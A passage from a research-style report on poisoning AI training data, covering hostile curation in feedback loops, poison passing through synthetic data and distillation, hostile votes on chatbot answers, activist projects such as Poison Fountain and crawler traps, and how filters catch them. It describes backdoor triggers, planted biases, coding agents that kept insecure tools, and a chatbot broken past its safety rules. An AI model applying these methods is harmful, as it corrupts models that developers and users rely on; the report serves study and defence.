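| 60% | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.41 |

The two sets of preferences are perfectly negatively correlated here and 40% of the picks are hostile, yet the average genuine weight still rises from 1.5 to 1.8. The average can therefore rise even when the guarantee no longer holds.

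In this example, the loop also works against a hostile minority. If hostile users make 40% of the picks, their favourite gets only 20% of the output, and if they make 20% of the picks, it gets none in the long run. The loop favours a hostile majority, whose favourite gets 80% of the output if they make 60% of the picks.

But this assumes that hostile users have preferences as mild as those of genuine users, who pick their favourite only twice as often as the alternative. If hostile users always pick the output that genuine users like less, the share of the preferred output settles at $1-2\phi$. A hostile share of 20% then makes 40% of the output the less-liked kind, and a share of 50% eliminates the preferred output. So a loop can amplify a small hostile group if its members always choose the same way and everyone else's preferences are mild.

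Original data pulls every row of the table towards an even split. This raises the preferred output's share when 60% or 80% of the picks are hostile, but lowers it when fewer are. Wei and Zhang prove a lower bound on the average genuine weight when training includes real data. If the preferences are negatively correlated, the bound is below the average for the real data alone, so they conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence by itself. With half original data and an 80% hostile share, their lower bound on the average weight is 1.1, while the formula gives 1.41. Adding real data can keep a model close to the original data, but it doesn't help the developer learn what users really like, so whether it is a good enough defence depends on the developer's aim.

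### Experiments with small pictures

Wei and Zhang tested hostile curation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes that Ferbach and colleagues also used. They gave aeroplanes a reward of 10 and each later class in the list one point less than the one before. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures and an automatic judge selected 25,000 of them to train the next model.

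With honest curation, the model produced more and more aeroplanes. The researchers then reversed 20% of the comparisons that the judge learned from, choosing them for their effect. The output shifted towards horses and ships, which are near the bottom of the list, and the average reward kept falling. A test with 100 classes gave a similar result.

They also compared five ways of choosing the comparisons over a single round. Honest curation gave an average reward of 6.36, while the hostile versions gave between 5.47 and 5.65. An equal mix of all ten classes would score 5.5, so one round of hostile curation roughly cancelled the benefit of selection but did not yet make the output much worse than that mix.

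Reversing a random 20% had no consistent effect. In one run, the average reward was still rising in the later rounds, and in another it fell gradually. Careless users therefore seem much less dangerous than coordinated ones.

The 20% in these experiments differs from a hostile share of 20% in the table. In the published procedure, a single judge trained on either the genuine comparisons or the altered ones selects all the pictures. The altered comparisons can therefore influence every choice, whereas in the formula genuine users make 80% of the picks. The attacker also has good information about genuine preferences and knows what share of its changes will succeed, which Wei and Zhang acknowledge may not be true in practice.

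Mixing real pictures into the training data moved the output back towards the real mix of classes, but not towards the classes users preferred. This result agrees with the last column of the table.

### Whether poison passes through a model's output

Hostile documents can affect later models if a poisoned model repeats their content in synthetic data. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this by poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, giving the model ordinary requests, and counting how many of its answers contained the poison.

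Very little of the poisoned models' synthetic data contained the planted falsehoods. One model gave a planted false answer every time the researchers asked about the subject, but only 0.22% of its synthetic data contained the falsehood. The paper's text gives such rates as below 0.1%, but its tables show rates as high as 1.1% for ordinary poisoning.

Little of the synthetic data is poisoned, mainly because people rarely ask about the poisoned subject. The poisoned share is roughly the share of requests that touch the subject, multiplied by how often the model then gives the poisoned answer. In four comparisons with large sets of requests, between 0.00% and 0.24% of the requests were relevant. Adding more poison can't raise the poisoned share above the share of relevant requests, because the attacker doesn't choose the requests.

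Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data is highly resistant to ordinary poisoning. Their conclusion is strongest for triggered attacks, since ordinary requests don't contain the trigger. It is weaker for false claims, because if the first model always gives the false answer, all the synthetic data about that subject is false, however little there is. In a set of 5,000 answers, 0.24% is only 12, but in a million it is 2,400. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger, so a low percentage of poisoned answers may not protect a developer who generates synthetic data at scale.

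Liang and colleagues also designed a variant whose poison appears in answers to unrelated requests. This poison did spread, and in many tests more than half of the synthetic data contained it. However, a model that inserts the same content into half of its ordinary answers should be fairly easy to notice if someone reads them.

### When a student model is more biased than its teacher

The effect of poisoned training data can also grow from one model to the next. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model's answers. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter teacher on 10,000 examples, including a few that promoted an invented company. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter student on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, covering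 ten tasks.

| Poisoned examples | Where the researchers looked for the promotion | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | The one task the attacker had targeted | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 50 | All ten tasks that the student trained on | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 | Tasks that neither model had trained on | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The first two increases are small compared with the variation between runs, which was 4 to 10 percentage points. The third is much larger, and three other pairs of models also showed a large increase on unfamiliar tasks.

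This result is compatible with the low rates Liang and colleagues found, because the requests were different. Here the attacker had samples of the kind of request the student's developer would use, so the student's training data was full of requests that triggered the bias. In the broader attack, only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples were poisoned, but if the teacher promoted the company in about 69% of its answers, about 69% of the student's training examples did too. This much larger share of poisoned examples probably explains why the student applied the bias more widely than the teacher.

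The experiment covers only one step from teacher to student. Xie and Hu describe subliminal learning, a related effect in which a student picks up a teacher's trait, such as a preference for owls, from unrelated data. The effect did not appear when teacher and student started from different base models. In Chaudhari and colleagues' study, by contrast, the bias was visible in the text and passed between different model families. Xie and Hu say researchers still need to find out whether such traits persist through several rounds of distillation.

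### What later processing removes

Developers often have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting removed poison meant to produce gibberish or repeated instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. This makes sense, because a good rewrite is supposed to keep a page's claims.

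Later training on clean data can also weaken the poison. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that included material favouring one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean examples. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. But *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that three further rounds of clean fine-tuning did not remove a poisoned behaviour from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. That poison was in reasoning examples used for fine-tuning, so the two studies differ in more than model size.

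*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines a different kind of loop, in which coding agents repeatedly modify their own tools and instructions and keep changes that score well on a benchmark. Poisoned benchmarks had led the agents to adopt insecure code for fetching web pages. The researchers then continued the process with a benchmark designed to remove that flaw. After ten more generations, one system had developed a secure tool but still used the insecure one in 8 of 30 test tasks. Another system deleted the insecure instructions entirely within five generations. Further generations alone did not remove the flaw, and the researchers found evidence of a clean-up only when they used their knowledge of the original poison to design a benchmark that selected against it.

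### Votes from hostile users

Many chatbots let users vote answers up or down, and developers can train later versions on those votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could exploit this without access to the training system. The attacker could write requests and vote, but the model wrote all the answers.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 examples in its feedback data. In multiple-choice questions about invented animals, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. After an attack that favoured insecure programming, 60% of the model's solutions contained insecure code.

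The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This is compatible with Wei and Zhang's formula if the hostile share is measured only among votes on the same subject, as with poisoned documents on narrow subjects. Hardly any ordinary users vote on answers about an invented animal or a particular false headline, so hostile users may cast 1% of all votes but nearly all the votes on that subject.

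The false claims had much less effect on answers to open-ended questions. With up to 5,000 feedback examples, 10% to 40% of them hostile, the model went back to its original answers about the animals and the news. Even with 5,000 hostile examples in a set of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows, such as an insecure programming habit, than to teach it a new fact. They describe the attack as comparably effective with direct preference optimisation, but report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

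*Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned preference data could corrupt a reward model, which scores answers during preference tuning. The corrupted model strongly preferred the poisoned answers, even to those the original data had marked as better. Feedback can also be harmful without an organised attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a real example of a user praising a chatbot after getting it to break its safety rules.

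### Effects on variety and general ability

Misdirected preferences don't necessarily reduce variety. In the two-output example, honest users alone eventually eliminate one output, while a hostile share of 40% keeps both. In Wei and Zhang's image experiments, selection concentrated the output on a few classes whether the curation was honest or hostile, and the hostile comparisons changed which classes survived. Wei and Zhang judged from sample images that quality did not decline significantly in either case.

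The language models mostly kept their general abilities too. Chaudhari and colleagues found that poisoned teachers and students did about as well as clean ones on 500 questions from five MMLU subjects. In Hillel and colleagues' test with invented animals, scores on a shortened MMLU stayed around 60%. Neither test could rule out a small decline, but both attacks changed the targeted behaviour far more than general ability.

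*Layer of Truth* (2025) does describe a loss of competence. Models trained for a long time on documents containing false facts kept giving the false answers, but their writing deteriorated into fragments and endless repetition. The paper attributes this deterioration to the loss of conversational skills the models had learned in earlier tuning. Long training on accurate documents might have had a similar effect. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, the control posts likewise caused some of the damage that might otherwise be blamed on junk.

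## Attempts to spoil training data on the public web, and the defences

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put hostile text directly into the training data. Activists and propagandists can only publish such text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it and a developer keeps it. Several groups are trying this, for very different reasons. However, the best-known incidents involved live web search, in which an already trained system looks up pages and summarises them.

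### False answers from live search

In June 2026, people who asked DuckDuckGo's Search Assist whether Donald Trump was dead got a summary stating that he had died of rabies. The false story came from r/poisonAI, a Reddit community that started in January and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). (The article calls it r/poison, but Reddit's spokesperson uses the longer name.) Members post invented stories for AI systems to pick up, to show how readily these systems present falsehoods as fact, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

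The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated explanation that attributes the false answer to poisoned training data. Live search is a much better explanation. The Reddit posts gave 7 June as the date of death, and the AI Incident Database's page on *DuckDuckGo* lists the false answer under 25 June, so there was hardly any time to train a model on the posts and release it. The answer also cited web pages, including an unrelated ABC News report and an article from a site called WKNA49. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but the blog post *When the Internet Lies to AI* describes a fake local news site. A model can summarise a false page without any change to its parameters, and a developer can correct the answer by keeping that page out of the search results.

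Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* also has a misleading title. It quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fictitious ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later, which is too soon for them to have learned it through training.

Businesses use the same method. 404 Media's *It is trivially easy to use Reddit to manipulate AI search* mentions companies that sell brand placements on Reddit to change AI search results. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that poisoning groups are doing much the same as these brands. A few pages can clearly mislead people who rely on AI summaries, but none of these cases is evidence that a model was damaged.

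Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonAI because it considers the posts clearly satirical. The satire may be obvious to people who read the posts on Reddit, but a search summary can drop the context that shows they are jokes.

### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain want to reach training data. The project appeared around the turn of 2026, and The Register first reported on it in January. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The organisers are anonymous. The Register's source said they work for major US AI companies, and Landymore repeats the claim without independent confirmation.

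Participating website owners send AI crawlers a stream of newly generated text and code instead of their normal pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 2,000 samples in August 2026 and had three people check 322 of them. The checkers found errors in about 68% of the samples they checked, such as broken logic, false facts or misuse of real software functions.

Public crawl records show very little of this material. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the project's feed in the first half of 2026. Two crawls from 2025 supplied more than 443 million documents to FineWeb. At that rate, 14 documents over six crawls would be roughly one in 100 million, a share at which the calculation for an ideal learner limits general harm to almost nothing. But the count leaves out pages that other websites served under their own addresses. The researchers looked for one such site in Common Crawl and found no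 record of it, and AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect.

The finding that 250 documents can plant a trigger is also weak evidence about Poison Fountain. Those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same phrase, whereas Poison Fountain's errors differ between documents, so they don't reinforce one another in the same way. A commenter raised this point when atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* on the forum Hacker News in January 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of how the project's output affects a trained model.

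### Crawler traps

People who run crawler traps mainly want to waste crawlers' time and bandwidth. The web security company Cloudflare offers a trap called AI Labyrinth, which leads crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages. Independent developers have released others, including Nepenthes and Iocaine.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* reports a test of Iocaine on a private machine. A crawler finished a normal site of similar design after 395 requests. In Iocaine's trap, each request revealed about four new addresses, and the crawler still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests. The harm measured was wasted requests, which a developer can contain by limiting the number of pages taken from each site.

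Trap pages can still enter training data as a side effect. Common Crawl stored 550 distinct documents from two traps in the first half of 2026, and one page from an earlier crawl reached FineWeb, as described above. Nobody seems to have published a test of how AI Labyrinth, or any other trap, affects a trained model.

### Altered images and mass-published news

Nightshade was designed to act through training, and researchers have measured its effect. Artists use it to alter an image so slightly that people barely notice, but a model trained on the image learns to link a prompt with the wrong content. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, in its survey of earlier work, reports that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. Later researchers found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or just enlarge the images first. Nightshade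 targets particular prompts, so its success in the laboratory doesn't show that it can make an image generator worse in general. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days, but downloads don't measure damage to commercial models.

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found the network's content in Common Crawl, along with material from another network called Glassbridge, and "further signs of LLM ingestion". This suggests that the articles can reach training data, but it doesn't show how much they changed a model's answers. A chatbot with web access could also repeat a Pravda story it had just found in a search. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to switch off web search and compare the model with one trained without those pages. Even a clear difference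 would probably be limited to particular political claims and not affect general ability.

### What crawling and filtering remove

Before training on web pages, a developer collects them, extracts their text, removes duplicates and filters what remains. Commercial developers disclose little about this work, so the best measurements come from pipelines that open projects have published.

Web crawls fail to capture the text of many hostile pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* followed eight sites that community members had named as sources of generated text, and Common Crawl had stored such text from only three. Of the others, one blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text in a way that left the archived page empty, and one returned only "too many requests" messages. Graf and colleagues also found that Common Crawl is unlikely to capture hostile text in online advertisements, because it saves a page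 before its adverts load.

Readers' comments survive much better. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages. They then replaced real comments with hostile ones in saved copies, without posting anything online, and put the pages through the pipeline for Dolma 3, the open corpus behind Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Basic rules about length, repetition and so on kept 28.8% of the resulting pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, or 5.5% after all three. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the final corpus is therefore

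$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters score whole pages, so a false comment can get through if it appears below a good article.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 hostile documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues compare these with the 250 documents that planted a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the hostile comments averaged 37.5 words, while those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less text. The estimate also assumes that every site with comments would publish the hostile comment and leave it up.

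Deduplication works against tools that reuse their text. A blogger's home-made trap served the same few pages under many addresses, and its 179 archived captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain and Nepenthes generate new text for each request or address, and only 16 of their 525 captures were duplicates. A developer therefore can't block Poison Fountain with a list of known texts.

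Quality filters respond mainly to format. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reproduced the pipelines behind three public corpora, and the table shows how much of each kind of text survived them.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
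| Unfiltered pages in all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English, which may be why Poison Fountain's text seems to do better than ordinary pages in the first two columns. If only English pages survived, FineWeb's pipeline kept about 31% of them and C4's kept about 54%. On that assumption, Poison Fountain's text survived less often than ordinary English pages in one pipeline and about as often in the other. Most of its losses came from a formatting rule that removed even more of the real technical documentation.

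DCLM also rejected nearly all the pages already in FineWeb, so its low figures aren't evidence that it detects errors. When the researchers applied only DCLM's quality classifier, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

Format also affects whether trap pages survive filtering. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the home-made trap's archived pages, a far higher share than it kept from Nepenthes. When the researchers recreated the home-made trap's page format with text from a simple word-chain model, changing one feature of the format cut survival from 91.9% to 16.4%.

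Code is even harder to screen. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About 65% of the hostile code it kept was defective, almost the same as before filtering. (This would matter only if someone uploaded the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's data comes from.)

Poison Fountain's text appears harder to catch than some of the Hacker News commenters thought. They suggested measuring how predictable it is, but its median perplexity was 31, against 42 for FineWeb, so it was more predictable than ordinary web text. They also suggested asking a language model whether it makes sense. When six language models checked the audited sample for errors, their agreement with the human checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human checkers scored 0.92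 with one another. Looking for functions that don't exist would not help much either, because real Python code referred to missing parts of the standard library about as often. Running the code against good tests should catch broken logic, but that takes much more work than scoring a file.

Developers can also limit how much they take from any one source. A cap would exclude most of a maze's pages, since Common Crawl stored 495 distinct pages from a single copy of Nepenthes, but it would do little about comments scattered across thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing snapshots of a page to find recent additions. However, comments and forums also contain first-hand human writing on subjects that few articles cover, so strict rules could remove some of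 the rare content that developers most need.

Developers can get warnings more easily from activists' own announcements. Community members had disclosed all three sites whose generated text reached Common Crawl, so a developer who read their posts could have blocked the sites.

### Trial runs, evaluation and earlier checkpoints

Developers may still detect hostile text that passes the filters by training a small model on a new batch of data and comparing it with one trained without that batch. Anonymous commenters in atomic128's thread say large companies do this routinely, but they cite no documents. The comparison should catch a batch as bad as the all-junk training sets in Xing and colleagues' experiments, but it could easily miss one with 20% junk, which hardly changed the scores in those experiments.

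Small trial models can also understate the effect of narrow poison. Graf and colleagues tested poison that favoured one company over a rival. The table shows how often the models preferred the favoured company when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, averaged over three pairs of companies.

| Model size | Clean, before tuning | Poisoned, before tuning | Clean, after tuning | Poisoned, after tuning |
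|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 55.3% | 58.3% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 52.5% | 63.7% | 51.3% | 53.6% |

Before tuning, the shift was 3 points in the smaller model and 11 points in the larger one, so a developer who tested only the smaller model would underestimate the effect on the larger one. The larger model had trained on 20 times as much text with the same percentage of poison, and therefore on 20 times as much poison, which came to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which used gibberish and language-switching text as poison, also found that sensitivity depends on a model's size and on how far its training has progressed.

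Clean tuning weakens the preference, which helps the developer but also makes the remaining bias harder to find. Standard benchmarks have no questions about which of two carmakers is better, so they would not reveal the bias, just as medical exams did not reveal the harm in the poisoned medical models. To find it, a developer would have to guess the subject in advance or compare a new model's answers with an older model's over a very wide range of questions.

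Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can return to one if something goes wrong. This works best when the damage is obvious and comes from a recent batch of data, such as an update on new web pages. If hostile text is spread through the whole corpus, even an early checkpoint has trained on some of it, and Graf and colleagues warn that repair may mean retraining from scratch. There seems to be no public account of a developer returning to a checkpoint because of hostile web pages, though companies may have done so without disclosing it.

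None of these steps would have prevented DuckDuckGo's false summary. Search tools need their own checks on sources when someone asks a question.

### The case for poisoning and the objections

Poison Fountain's organisers say they agree with AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence is a threat to humanity. Landymore reports that an insider told The Register that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, and that only weapons are left. Many artists and website owners object more narrowly to companies taking their work without permission or payment. One Hacker News commenter compared poisoning to copy protection, since only companies that take data without paying get the poisoned version.

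Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) presents poisoning as a modern version of civil disobedience and sabotage, citing the Alabama bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks' protest and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. The salt is a closer comparison than the boycott, in which people stopped using a service themselves. It affected the hotel's guests, and poisoners also try to spoil a service that other people use.

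TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* similarly objects that large commercial models are hard to poison because companies filter their data, while systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets and fewer checks. The article gives no actual cases, but the earlier calculation for narrow subjects supports the general point.

Smaller developers are probably also more exposed. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects publish their sources and filters, so attackers can learn how to get past them. They also expect that hostile text could fill a larger share of the web in languages with little online text, which would hurt groups building models for those languages. Large companies can afford more screening. One Hacker News commenter worried that poisoning would therefore strengthen the biggest firms' hold on the market,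 the opposite of what many supporters of poisoning want.

Some supporters accept unreliable models if that slows AI down, or even want models to be unreliable. In atomic128's thread, one commenter welcomed a loss of trust in AI, and another argued that any period of worse models would allow time for "real action". That argument works only if poisoning delays the companies building the most capable models. If their filters and testing work better than other developers', poisoning would mainly delay smaller developers and expose their users to errors.
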